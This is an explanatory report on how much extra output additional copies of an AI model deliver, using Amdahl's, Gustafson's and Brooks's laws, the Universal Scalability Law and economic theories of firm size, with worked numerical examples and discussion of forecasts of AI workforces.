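# Diminishing returns and coordination costs in AI workforces made of many copies

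## What a workforce of AI copies is and what adding copies can mean

A workforce of AI copies is a group of instances of one AI model, all started from the same file and working at the same time, on separate jobs or a shared one. A company that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find, hire and train that person, while a company that owns a good model only has to run another copy. How much each additional copy adds depends on what the copies are doing.

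### Weights, copies and context

The models discussed here are large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and produce text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its output is useful. The weights hold what the model has learned. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost that produces a "non-rival" good, meaning that one person's use of the weights doesn't make them less available to others. A copy is one running instance of the model, and copies that start from identical weights have shared weights. A new copy therefore has the same skills as the existing ones and needs no training of its own.

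Each copy needs computing power to run. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones and average about three quarters of an English word. Every token takes a certain amount of calculation on expensive chips, so the number of tokens a copy uses is a measure of what it costs. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour. That cost $1 to $10 at the prices of the time, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. An employer pays this cost again for every copy and every hour of work.

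Copies of a model have the same weights, but each has its own context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context as the sequence of tokens that goes into the model for a given run. It includes the instructions, the documents, and the record of the work so far. Two copies given the same context start out alike, but if one then reads the billing code and the other reads the login code, neither knows what the other found unless someone passes it on.

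Copies also can't read all of each other's work, because a model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that these windows grew from 100,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 to 2 million for xAI's Grok 4.20 in February 2026. But reasoning gets worse as the context fills, an effect called context rot, so the useful window is often much smaller than the official one. At Epoch AI's rate for GPT-5, work that fills a person's eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens. As a rough estimate, a hundred copies doing a hundred such days of work would use at least 80 million tokens, forty times what a 2-million-token window holds. Each copy therefore has to rely on summaries of the others' work, which leave out some details.

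An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reacting to the results. In this report, an agent is usually a single copy. Agents can also hand work to other agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a common arrangement in which one LLM breaks a task into parts, delegates them to workers and combines their results. The agent in charge is called the orchestrator. It can have the same weights as the workers, and its context limits how much of their work it can take in.

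### More jobs, a faster job, or a better answer

Someone who can afford ten copies where one would do can spend the extra nine on quite different things.

The simplest reason to add copies is throughput, which means doing more unrelated jobs in the same time. If a shop has a thousand customers waiting for replies about refunds, one copy answers them in turn, while a thousand copies answer them all at once. No copy needs to know what another is writing, so output rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The marginal return, meaning the output one more copy adds, stays level until the jobs run out or some shared resource does, such as the staff who approve large refunds. After that, another copy adds nothing, however good it is. The value of the added output can fall well before then, since a sensible shop does its most valuable jobs first.

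Finishing one job sooner is harder. Suppose a single copy needs ten hours to translate a long technical manual: half an hour to settle the vocabulary, nine hours for the chapters and half an hour for a final read. Ten copies can share the chapters and translate them in 54 minutes. The vocabulary still has to come first and the final read last, and dividing the text and reconciling the chapters takes, say, another six minutes. The job now takes two hours.

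Speedup is the time one worker needs for a job divided by the time N workers need for the same job, which here is ten hours divided by two, or 5. Parallel efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of workers, here 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. An efficiency of 1 would mean that N workers finish the job N times as fast as one. If the team doubles to twenty, the chapters take 27 minutes, reconciling them takes perhaps nine, and the whole job takes 1.6 hours, for a speedup of 6.25 and an efficiency of about 0.31. The first nine added copies save eight hours in total, and the next ten save another 24 minutes.

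| Copies | Hours to finish | Speedup | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 6.25 | 0.31 |

Two things limit this team's speedup. The first is its serial fraction, the hour of work that the copies can't divide among themselves, which would keep the speedup below 10 even with a million copies. The second is coordination cost, which is the time and tokens spent dividing the work, communicating, waiting and merging the results, and the errors that result. Better tools or communication could reduce the coordination cost, but the vocabulary would still have to come before the chapters.

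Idle time costs less with copies than with people. While one copy settles the vocabulary, the other nine wait. An employer would have to pay nine idle human translators for that half hour, but idle copies write no tokens and cost little or nothing. A team of copies can therefore have poor parallel efficiency, measured by elapsed time, and still cost only slightly more than a single copy. Conversely, if each of the ten copies has to read the entire manual before translating its own chapter, the team reads the manual ten times, which raises the token cost but adds little to the elapsed time.

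The remaining use is to make several attempts at one job and keep the best or most common result. Anthropic's engineers call this "voting" and distinguish it from "sectioning", which splits a job into independent parts that run side by side. In their example of voting, several prompts review the same piece of code for security holes, and each flags any problem it finds.

Repeated attempts at the same problem have diminishing returns because each new attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed. Suppose each attempt at a hard programming problem succeeds 30% of the time, the attempts are independent, and a reliable test identifies any correct solution. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which is 51% for two attempts, 76% for four, 94% for eight and 99.7% for sixteen. The second attempt adds 21 percentage points, while the last eight of the sixteen together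 add fewer than six.

Both conditions in that example matter, and both are harder to meet with copies. Copies share weights, so their attempts may not be independent. In the extreme case, the 30% means that the model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, so sixteen attempts do no better than one. Real copies fall between this extreme and full independence, because they sample their words with some randomness but have the same gaps in knowledge. Mistakes that copies tend to make together are called correlated errors, and they weaken every scheme in which one copy checks another.

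The other condition is a reliable test. Without one, the copies have to vote, and voting amplifies whichever answer they already tend to give. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote of three independent copies is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

### A case with thousands of agents

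Real projects mix these uses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a study by OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research that used data on how millions of mouse brain cells respond when researchers disrupt particular genes. Each agent took one genetic change, examined how the cells responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the findings into an atlas. The agents finished in 32 minutes, and the team estimated that people would need months to a year to go through the same material one change at a time.

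That is an enormous gain in time, but it isn't a speedup in the sense defined above, because the kind of worker changed along with the number of workers. Measuring the speedup would require timing a single agent on all the genes. The researchers did compare the swarm with a single agent, but on references cited and expert preference. Given the largest workload, the single agent cited 11 references and the swarm cited more than 700. Experts who did not know which system had written which report preferred the swarm's 75% of the time. The reference count measures coverage and the expert preference measures something closer to quality, but neither shows whether the proposed links between genes and disease are real, which the scientists still have to test in the laboratory.

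The job suited copies unusually well because the literature on one gene can be read without waiting for the results on another. Most of the work could be done in parallel, and only the last step, combining the findings, made it one project. Thousands of agents may not do as well at writing one operating system or proving one theorem, where the parts depend on each other.

### What depends on the answer

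Forecasts of AI's economic and scientific effects often begin by counting workers. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the number of AI workers by dividing the available computing power by the amount one worker needs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do a person's work.) The post compares a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to a doubling of the US workforce.

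Counts of AI workers are imprecise. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day of human work. Based on the speed of human thought, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, and GPT-5's daily output equals that of 80 million people. The figure falls to between 2.4 million and 24 million people when the conversion uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for tasks of known length. Epoch AI also warned that these systems could not fully substitute for human workers.

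Newer counts are far higher. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated for Epoch AI that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, where an agent is one continuously running session. These agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, in a country with about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye note that this compares only hours and that the quality of the work varies. They leave open whether there will be enough demand for so many agents.

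The chip industry has begun to measure its products in the same unit. NVIDIA reports results on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark of how many coding agents a system can run at once, per chip and per megawatt, while still responding fast enough. The benchmark replays recorded sessions, so it doesn't test whether running more agents gets more work done.

Forecasts differ on whether the work of many copies adds up. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the "powerful AI" that he thinks may arrive within a few years. He writes that the chips used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies could "act independently on unrelated tasks", or work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". Collaboration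 takes humans considerable time and effort, and it may take copies a similar amount if they do it in the same way. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world, or the software the copies use, may limit them.

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much lower coordination costs. In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, once a company has one AI as good as its best engineer, "the marginal copy costs pennies" and only computing power limits the number of engineers. The copies would pass each other their internal representations directly instead of writing messages, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel labels the essay as speculation and gives it a 25% chance of being roughly right. His conclusion depends on both shared weights and a channel between copies that carries far more than text does, but agents today mostly send each other text.

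*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes an equally large workforce with a much smaller effect. A fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model, which the forecasters equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. The company's progress in algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. Since the forecasters credit about half of past AI progress to larger amounts of computing power, the overall speed of progress only doubles. They call the factor of four an uncertain best guess.

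Most of the disagreement about what AI copies will do lies between 1.5 million engineers and a factor of four. The gap doesn't necessarily make the LessWrong comparison wrong. A hundred million AI workers spread over a whole economy would mostly do unrelated jobs, so adding up their work is a fair first guess as long as there are enough jobs worth doing. The fictional company has all its copies on one project, building better AI, where some work has to wait for other work and for the results of experiments. A forecaster who adds up the copies' work in the same way for the research project will overestimate, perhaps by a factor of thousands.

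Evidence on the size of that overestimate comes from several fields that measure different things. Formal models of parallel work and many studies of human teams focus on time. Experiments on groups of AI agents mostly report accuracy and token use. Builders of large agent teams and economists who study firms look at working software and shipped products, while growth models of automated research concern the pace of discovery. A gain on one measure doesn't imply a gain on another. For example, a team might finish in half the time but use six times as many tokens.

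## Formal models of how much parallel workers can speed up a job

Computer designers worked out most of the mathematics of parallel work long before anyone could run copies of an AI model, because they had to choose between building one fast processor and connecting many slower ones. Their formulas use a few numbers about a job to calculate how long N workers need to finish it, whether the workers are processors, programmers or AI copies. The results are only as accurate as those numbers, which are hard to obtain for jobs done by AI copies.

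### Amdahl's law

Take a job that one worker would finish in 100 hours. Suppose that five of those hours are serial and that any number of workers can split the other 95 evenly. Nobody can start on the divisible work during the serial hours, so N workers need

T(N) = 5 + 95/N hours.

If a job takes one worker 100 hours, and five of those hours are work that can't be divided, ten workers finish in 14.5 hours, a speedup of 6.9. A hundred workers finish in 5.95 hours, a speedup of 16.8. The job always takes more than five hours, however many workers are added, so the speedup never reaches 20.

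| Workers | Hours to finish | Speedup | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 | 0.02 |

Under Amdahl's law, N workers speed up a job with serial fraction s by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N), which cannot exceed 1/s. The gains shrink early. If a job would take one worker 100 hours, five of them serial, then with 19 workers the divisible work takes five hours, as long as the serial work, and the speedup is already half its limit. Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves 51 minutes.

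The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer. Amdahl (1967) argued against colleagues who thought the future of computing lay in connecting many processors. The paper contains no formula. Its argument starts from the finding that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were for "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. This housekeeping appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, and he concluded that parallel processing could raise throughput by five to seven times at most.

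Amdahl could estimate the serial fraction by counting instructions, but no one has a comparable count for writing a large program or running a research project, so forecasters have to guess. With 1,000 workers, a serial fraction of 5% gives a speedup of 20, 1% gives 91, and 0.1% gives 500. A forecaster can hardly tell these fractions apart by looking at how a job is done today.

### Jobs that grow with the workforce

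Twenty years later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Serial work took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, so Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. But Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

The group got these figures by making the problem larger as the machine grew. Engineers who get a larger computer usually add detail to a simulation, with a finer grid or more time steps, until it takes about as long as they are willing to wait, rather than run the old simulation faster. Loading the program and reading the input take about as long as before, so nearly all the added work is parallel.

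If a job takes a hundred workers 100 hours, with 5 hours of serial work and 95 hours of parallel work, a single worker would need 5 + 95 × 100 = 9,505 hours. The hundred workers are therefore about 95 times as fast. Gustafson's formula for this "scaled speedup" with N workers is N + (1 − N)s′, where s′ is the serial share of the time the team takes.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. Amdahl's 16.8 and Gustafson's 95 are consistent because they describe jobs of different sizes. Five serial hours are 5% of a 100-hour job but only 0.05% of a 9,505-hour job, and Amdahl's formula with a serial fraction of 0.05% also gives 95.

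A company that wants a particular product by a particular date needs Amdahl's law, which gives the time N workers need for a job of fixed size. Gustafson's law gives the amount of work N workers can do in a fixed time, which matters more to a laboratory with more genes to investigate than it will ever finish. The gene atlas was the second kind of job, since the researchers could have added genes along with agents.

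A growing job may still not meet the conditions needed for a near-proportional gain. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), scaled speedup escapes Amdahl's limit if each processor communicates only with its immediate neighbours, because communication then stays a constant share of the work. The report also distinguishes doing more work from solving a larger problem. With the usual method of multiplying two square tables of numbers, the work grows with the cube of their width, so 95 times as much work handles tables only about 4.6 times as wide.

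When AI agents do the work, the person supervising them may limit the speedup. Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* applies both laws to programmers who use AI agents. It predicts that they will take on more work, as Gustafson's engineers did, until coordinating the agents becomes the bottleneck, and it is pessimistic about handing that coordination to other agents. The forecast is based on analogy and has no measurements behind it. For example, a programmer who needs 15 minutes to check each agent's daily output can keep up with 32 agents in an eight-hour day, and the output of any more would go unchecked.

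### The longest chain of steps

Amdahl's formula divides a job into a part that workers cannot share and a part that they can share perfectly. Most jobs instead consist of many steps of different sizes, some of which need the results of others. No team, however large, can finish such a job in less time than its critical path takes, which is the most time-consuming chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

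The critical path also gives a guarantee in the other direction. Let W be the total hours of work and L the length of the critical path. If no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start, and if coordination costs nothing, then

T(N) ≤ L + (W − L)/N.

The proof starts with the step that finishes last and traces back through the steps that held it up, which form a chain. At any moment, either someone is working on this chain or its next step is ready but no worker is free. In the second case, all N workers are busy with work outside the chain. If the chain is C hours long, there are W − C hours of other work, which can keep all N workers busy for at most (W − C)/N hours. The whole job therefore takes at most C + (W − C)/N hours. This bound is largest when C equals L, the length of the longest chain.

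With 100 hours of work and a five-hour critical path, ten workers need at most 14.5 hours, the same figure Amdahl's law gives. They might finish sooner, since some of the other work may fit alongside the critical path, but 100 hours of work split among ten workers takes at least ten hours.

A job's critical path can also be much longer than its obviously serial part. Suppose the 95 divisible hours come in 19 five-hour pieces that can't be split further. The critical path is then the five serial hours plus one piece, or ten hours. The maximum speedup falls from 20 to 10, and a twentieth worker has nothing to do.

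Both the critical path and the serial fraction describe a plan for doing a job, and people can change the plan. A program might take ten hours to design, 40 hours to write the part that stores the data, 40 hours to write the screens that display it and ten hours to test. If the person writing the screens has to see the finished storage code first, the critical path is the whole 100 hours and a second worker doesn't help. If the designers spend four more hours writing down exactly what the storage code will accept and return, two people can write the two parts at the same time, and the job takes 64 hours. If the designers instead spend ten extra hours specifying eight independent parts of ten hours each, eight people can finish the job in 40 hours. The total work rises to 110 hours and the parallel efficiency is only 0.31, but the job is done two and a half times as fast as under the original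 plan.

When IBM was developing Operating System/360 in the 1960s, managers decided that every programmer should see everyone else's material, and each had a copy of a project workbook that grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should instead agree on how the parts connect and hide the inside of each part from everyone else. Frederick Brooks, who had managed work on the system, at first dismissed this as a recipe for disaster, but conceded in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) that Parnas had been right.

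A serial fraction measured on today's projects may be too high for AI copies, because companies planned those projects for a handful of expensive people and had no reason to spend weeks preparing work for a thousand. Redesigning a project can't remove every dependency, though. A scientist, for example, has to run an experiment before analysing its results. A specification can also be wrong, and then everyone who relied on it has to redo their part.

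### Brooks's law

The formulas so far leave out the extra work that dividing a job creates. Brooks made this problem famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing software projects. Managers measured jobs in man-months, as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks accepted that this works for picking cotton, where the workers don't need to talk to each other, but he saw several reasons why it fails in software.

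Some tasks can't be split at all. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks gives the example of pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. He thought much debugging was similar, since a programmer often has to fix one fault before the next one shows. Newcomers also need training in the technology, the goals and the plan, and the total training effort rises in proportion to their number. Communication is the greatest burden. If each worker has to coordinate separately with every other worker, n people have n(n − 1)/2 channels between them, so three people have three channels, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950.

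From this he drew what he called an outrageous oversimplification, now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He illustrates it with a job of 12 man-months assigned to three people for four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, leaving two people to do the work. At the end of that month, more than seven man-months remain for a team of five with one month left, and Brooks concludes that the product will be as late as if nobody had joined.

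Training alone doesn't produce that result. Five people would finish seven man-months of work in 1.4 months, so the project would end after 4.4 months, compared with five months for the original three people. For the newcomers to save no time, something else has to add three man-months of work. Brooks points to the work lost when a job divided among three people is redivided among five, and to extra testing at the end, but he doesn't estimate either.

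McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, called the example's month of training "absurdly conservative" for a project only two months old, since three people could hardly have produced enough by then to take a month to explain. He accepted that adding staff eventually becomes counterproductive, but only in the last phase of a project, and he pointed out that managers rarely know which phase they are in. Many late projects are much further from the end than anyone thinks, so newcomers have time to become useful. A 2019 piece in Communications of the ACM went further and called the law "a definition of bad management".

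McConnell also noted that experience can't settle whether adding staff delays a project, because when a project adds staff and then misses its new deadline, nobody knows when it would have finished without them. The deadline may have been unrealistic from the start. Brooks's law is best read as a list of the kinds of extra work a growing team takes on. The amount of extra work depends on when people join and how well the designers have separated the parts.

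Training time rises in proportion to the number of newcomers, so a long enough project recovers that time. Brooks still thought a large project could absorb people only slowly, and the book's *Notes and References* cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that such a project can add about 30% to its staff in a year before growth strains the informal contacts it depends on. Pairwise communication is a bigger problem in the long run, because doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of channels, and at some size communication takes more time than the extra workers save.

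### When more workers produce less

Neil Gunther, who analyses the performance of computer systems, has a formula that includes such a turning point. He calls it the Universal Scalability Law:

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1)).

C(N) is the output of N workers divided by the output of one, which for a fixed job is the speedup. Gunther's *How to Quantify Scalability* explains that α stands for contention, the time workers spend queueing for something they share, and β stands for coherency, the delay while workers exchange data to bring their separate versions into agreement. On a team of AI programmers, contention would include waiting to add a change to the one official version of the program, and coherency would include reading about everyone else's changes.

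If β is zero, the formula turns into Amdahl's law with α as the serial fraction. To see what β adds, apply the formula to the 100-hour job with α = 0.05 and β = 0.001. The time in hours is

T(N) = 95/N + 5 + 0.1(N − 1).

Each extra worker adds six minutes of coordination to the job, because everyone has one more colleague to keep up with. The number of pairs of workers grows roughly with the square of the team's size, but the whole team shares the work of coordinating, so the delay grows only linearly. Each additional worker also saves less time than the one before.

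| Workers | Divisible work (hours) | Serial work (hours) | Keeping up (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 15.4 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 3.1 | 5 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 99.9 | 105.0 | 0.95 |

The job finishes fastest when the time saved by one more worker equals the extra time spent coordinating with it. This happens at √((1 − α)/β) workers, or about 31 in this example, with a speedup of 9. A hundred workers give a speedup of 6.3, slightly less than ten workers do, and a thousand workers are slower than one.

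If better coordination cuts β to a quarter of its value, the best team size doubles to about 62 workers, but the peak speedup rises only from 9 to 12.4. The five hours of serial work would keep the speedup below 20 even if β were zero.

There is good evidence that computer systems behave like this. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, fitted the formula to measurements of the business software WebSphere and got α = 0.18 and β = 0.00047, which puts the peak at about 42 simultaneous users. They write that output in such tests normally peaks and then falls. But a good fit doesn't show what causes the fall, and Gunther warns that an engineer can't work out what to fix from two numbers.

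There is much less evidence that teams of people or AI copies follow the same curve. Gunther says that his formula contains Brooks's law, and Holtman and Gunther describe a similarity between the two. Both the formula and the law include a pairwise cost, but the formula describes a settled team and has no term for newcomers who join a late project. *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* (2015) applies the formula by analogy to growing companies, with C(N) as the amount of work N people can get done. For AI agents, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, propose a speedup rule modelled on Amdahl's and say that nobody has validated it as a law. Experiments that vary the number of agents on a task can test such rules directly.

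The pairwise cost also depends on who has to talk to whom. If every worker deals with the same few neighbours however large the team becomes, the time each spends coordinating stays constant and the peak disappears. Having workers report only to an orchestrator also cuts the number of channels, from 4,950 to 100 for a hundred workers. But if the orchestrator takes six minutes over each report and reads them one at a time, it needs ten hours, and the job is no faster than before. Ten deputies who each read ten reports and then pass a summary to the orchestrator would bring the reading down to two hours. However, the orchestrator would then see only summaries of summaries, and important details may be lost at either step.

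### Faster copies compared with more copies

These limits apply to adding workers but not to speeding up a single worker. Ten copies finish the 100-hour job in 14.5 hours, while a single copy that runs ten times as fast finishes it in 10. The fast copy gets through the five serial hours in 30 minutes, but the ten ordinary copies can't shorten them. A copy running at 20 times normal speed finishes the whole job in five hours, a time that ordinary copies can approach but never reach, however many there are. A single fast copy also doesn't have to coordinate with other workers.

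Amdahl compared adding a processor with building a larger single machine, using the computers of his day. Two processors with a shared memory needed about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switches between them, and delivered about 1.8 times the performance. Price records of the time suggested that a single machine with twice the hardware would be four times as powerful. AI chips may not follow the same rule, so buying speed may cost more or less than buying copies, but only speed can shorten the serial part of a job.

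The serial fraction of a job, the part that can't be split among workers, matters for forecasts that multiply workers' speed by their number, as *AI 2027* does when it counts 50,000 fast coders as 1.5 million ordinary ones. On a single job with a serial fraction of 5%, 1.5 million ordinary coders would finish about 20 times as fast as one ordinary coder, while 50,000 coders who each work at 30 times normal speed would finish about 600 times as fast. The two workforces are equally productive only when there are enough separate jobs to keep everyone busy. Growth models of automated research usually express the loss from parallel work as a single exponent, the parallelization penalty λ.

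Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a copy spends waiting. Suppose that two of the five serial hours are spent on a test that runs on an ordinary computer. The copy with ten times the speed then needs 11.8 hours, and no speed could bring the job below two hours. Amdahl's law applies again, with the waiting time as the part that can't be sped up. Brooks's rule of thumb for a software schedule gives one third to planning, one sixth to coding and half to testing. If AI wrote the code instantly and changed nothing else, a 12-month project would still take ten months.

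### Errors, quality and unknown plans

Every formula above treats work as finished once someone has spent the hours on it. In real projects some of that work is wrong, and the number of workers affects how many hours a mistake wastes. Suppose the design for a report with 95 one-hour chapters has a flaw that shows up as soon as anyone finishes a chapter. A single writer loses an hour and corrects the design. If 95 writers start together, all of them finish a flawed chapter before anyone can warn the others, and the team loses 95 hours. The team still finishes the report much sooner than the single writer, but it does nearly twice as much work.

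The formulas also leave out the quality of the result. A job that ten copies finish in two hours counts the same however well its parts fit together. Dividing a job among AI copies could make the result worse or better. Chapters by different copies may contradict each other. But because of context rot, a copy that has seen only one chapter may handle it better than a copy that is on its tenth. No value of α or β can represent such an improvement.

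The most serious limitation of the critical path is that calculating it requires knowing the steps and their order in advance. Programmers and scientists often discover the next step from the result of the last. Suppose a program has stopped working after 1,024 changes, one of which introduced the fault. A one-hour test shows whether the fault was already present after a given change. One worker tests the middle of the list, then the middle of the half that must contain the fault, and so on, finding the faulty change in ten hours. A team can't divide those ten tests among its members, because each test depends on the result of the one before, so Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.

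A team can do better by abandoning that plan and running tests before it knows which ones it will need. With 31 workers, the team can test 31 evenly spaced points at once, narrow the search to 32 changes, and find the fault in the second hour. With 1,023 workers it can test every point at once and finish in one hour, a speedup of ten, but it runs 1,023 tests where the lone worker needed ten. The speedup for N workers is roughly the base-2 logarithm of N + 1, so each doubling of the team adds about one to the speedup.

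## Why human organizations lose output as they grow, and which losses copying could remove

Gunther's formula includes a number for the output lost to keeping workers in sync, but it doesn't explain why that loss occurs. Economists have tried to explain it, mostly while asking why one giant firm doesn't do everything. Ronald Coase raised that question in 1937. *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) restates his answer that a firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market.

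Some later theories of why organizing is difficult start from the fact that people know different things, and others from the fact that people want different things. Copies of one model may well want the same thing, so how much of the loss copying could remove depends heavily on which explanation accounts for most of it.

### Knowledge that nobody has in full

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because the facts the planner needs never exist in one place. He accepted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but it would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics don't convey this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences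 may be important to a decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should lie with the "man on the spot", who then needs some way of learning what is happening elsewhere.

Prices do much of the coordinating in a market. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin, though only a handful know why.

Hayek's distinction is close to the one between a model's weights and its context. Shared weights give every copy the same general knowledge, like that of the expert committee. But if a test server crashed ten minutes ago, only the copy that noticed has that fact in its context. Copies can pass on such knowledge more easily than the shipper can pass on a feel for the trade, because a copy's context is mostly text, which a company can store and give to another copy.

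A copy can't read all of its colleagues' work, and even short reports add up. If each copy writes a 2,000-token report every hour, a member of a team of 1,000 has almost 2 million tokens of reports to read every hour. The team needs a way to determine what each copy can safely ignore, much as the price of tin lets its users respond to a shortage without knowing the cause. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes groups of agents that coordinate through market-like rules on tasks from mathematics to hardware design and gradually take on specialized roles.

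### Control lost between layers

Inside a firm, managers coordinate work through instructions and reports instead of prices. Oliver Williamson's 1967 theory of firm size starts from the distortion of those messages as people pass them along. According to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), he drew on experiments by Bartlett in which people passed stories and pictures down a chain. In one case, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous version, and the final drawing was a recognizable cat.

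Williamson defined control, written a, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If a is the same at every layer, the production workers in a firm with n levels carry out aⁿ⁻¹ of the top manager's intentions. If a is 0.9 and each manager has ten subordinates, a firm with 100 production workers has three levels and they carry out 81% of those intentions, while a firm with a million has seven levels and they carry out 53%.

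Total output still rises with each new layer, because ten times as many workers do nine times as much useful work. Wages make further growth unprofitable. Suppose that a production worker earns 1, that people at each level earn 50% more than those one level below, and that a worker whose effort all goes toward the top manager's goals produces 2 after expenses other than wages.

| Levels | Production workers | Value of useful work | Wages | Surplus |
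|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,458 | 1,176 | 282 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 13,122 | 11,764 | 1,358 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 118,098 | 117,646 | 452 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 1,062,882 | 1,176,469 | −113,587 |

The best size in this model is 10,000 workers. If the loss per layer drops from 10% to 5%, the best number of levels rises from five to eleven, with ten billion production workers. The model leaves out everything else that limits a firm, so that number isn't a literal estimate, but it shows how sensitive the best size is to the loss per layer. Slightly more accurate communication among copies could therefore justify far larger organizations than people have managed to run.

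There is good reason to expect instructions to pass down more accurately among AI agents than among people. Bartlett's subjects retold stories from memory, whereas an orchestrator can forward the original instruction word for word through any number of layers, and an agent at the bottom can look it up again. Reports going up are harder to keep complete. Williamson's second reason for control loss was that a top executive who is already fully occupied can take in news from new departments only by giving up detail about the old ones. An orchestrator with a full context has the same limit. Williamson held that control loss occurs "even if the objectives are perfectly consonant" with those of the superiors, so loyalty alone doesn't prevent it.

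Other economists disputed the limit on size. Calvo and Wellisz argued that the limit depends on how managers supervise, and that it disappears if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Marris and Mueller built a model in which organizations can grow without end. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both views and claim, based on a simulation, that every organization, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable. Their simulation assumes that part of every message gets garbled, which is reasonable for conversation but not for forwarding a file.

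### Specialists

Firms put up with these losses partly because a larger group lets its members specialize. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994), workers start out with identical talents. A team of n people splits the tasks behind one product evenly, so the larger the team, the fewer tasks each person practises and the better they get at them. Output per person therefore rises with n, but so does coordination cost per person, which in the paper includes shirking, misunderstandings, and "hold-up", where a member whose part is indispensable demands a bigger share. The team is at its best size when one more member would add as much cost as benefit.

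Suppose each member of an n-person team produces 10√n and loses n to coordination. Net output per person is highest with 25 members, who each produce 50 and lose 25. If coordination losses halve, the best size rises to 100 members, who each net 50 instead of 25.

Copying also removes one gain from dividing labour, the skill workers acquire through practice. A surgeon outperforms a doctor who operates occasionally because the surgeon has had more practice. Copies all have the same knowledge of surgery and tax law in their weights, and doing tax returns all day doesn't change the weights. Becker and Murphy point out that if the benefit of dividing labour doesn't grow with the size of the team, and there are any coordination costs, the efficient team is one worker. So if acquired skill were the only reason to divide labour, the best team of copies would be a single copy.

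There are still two reasons to use a team of copies. The team can finish sooner, within the limits of the critical path, and its members can fill their contexts with different information. A copy becomes a billing specialist after minutes of reading the billing code, rather than years of practice, and remains one until its context is full or lost.

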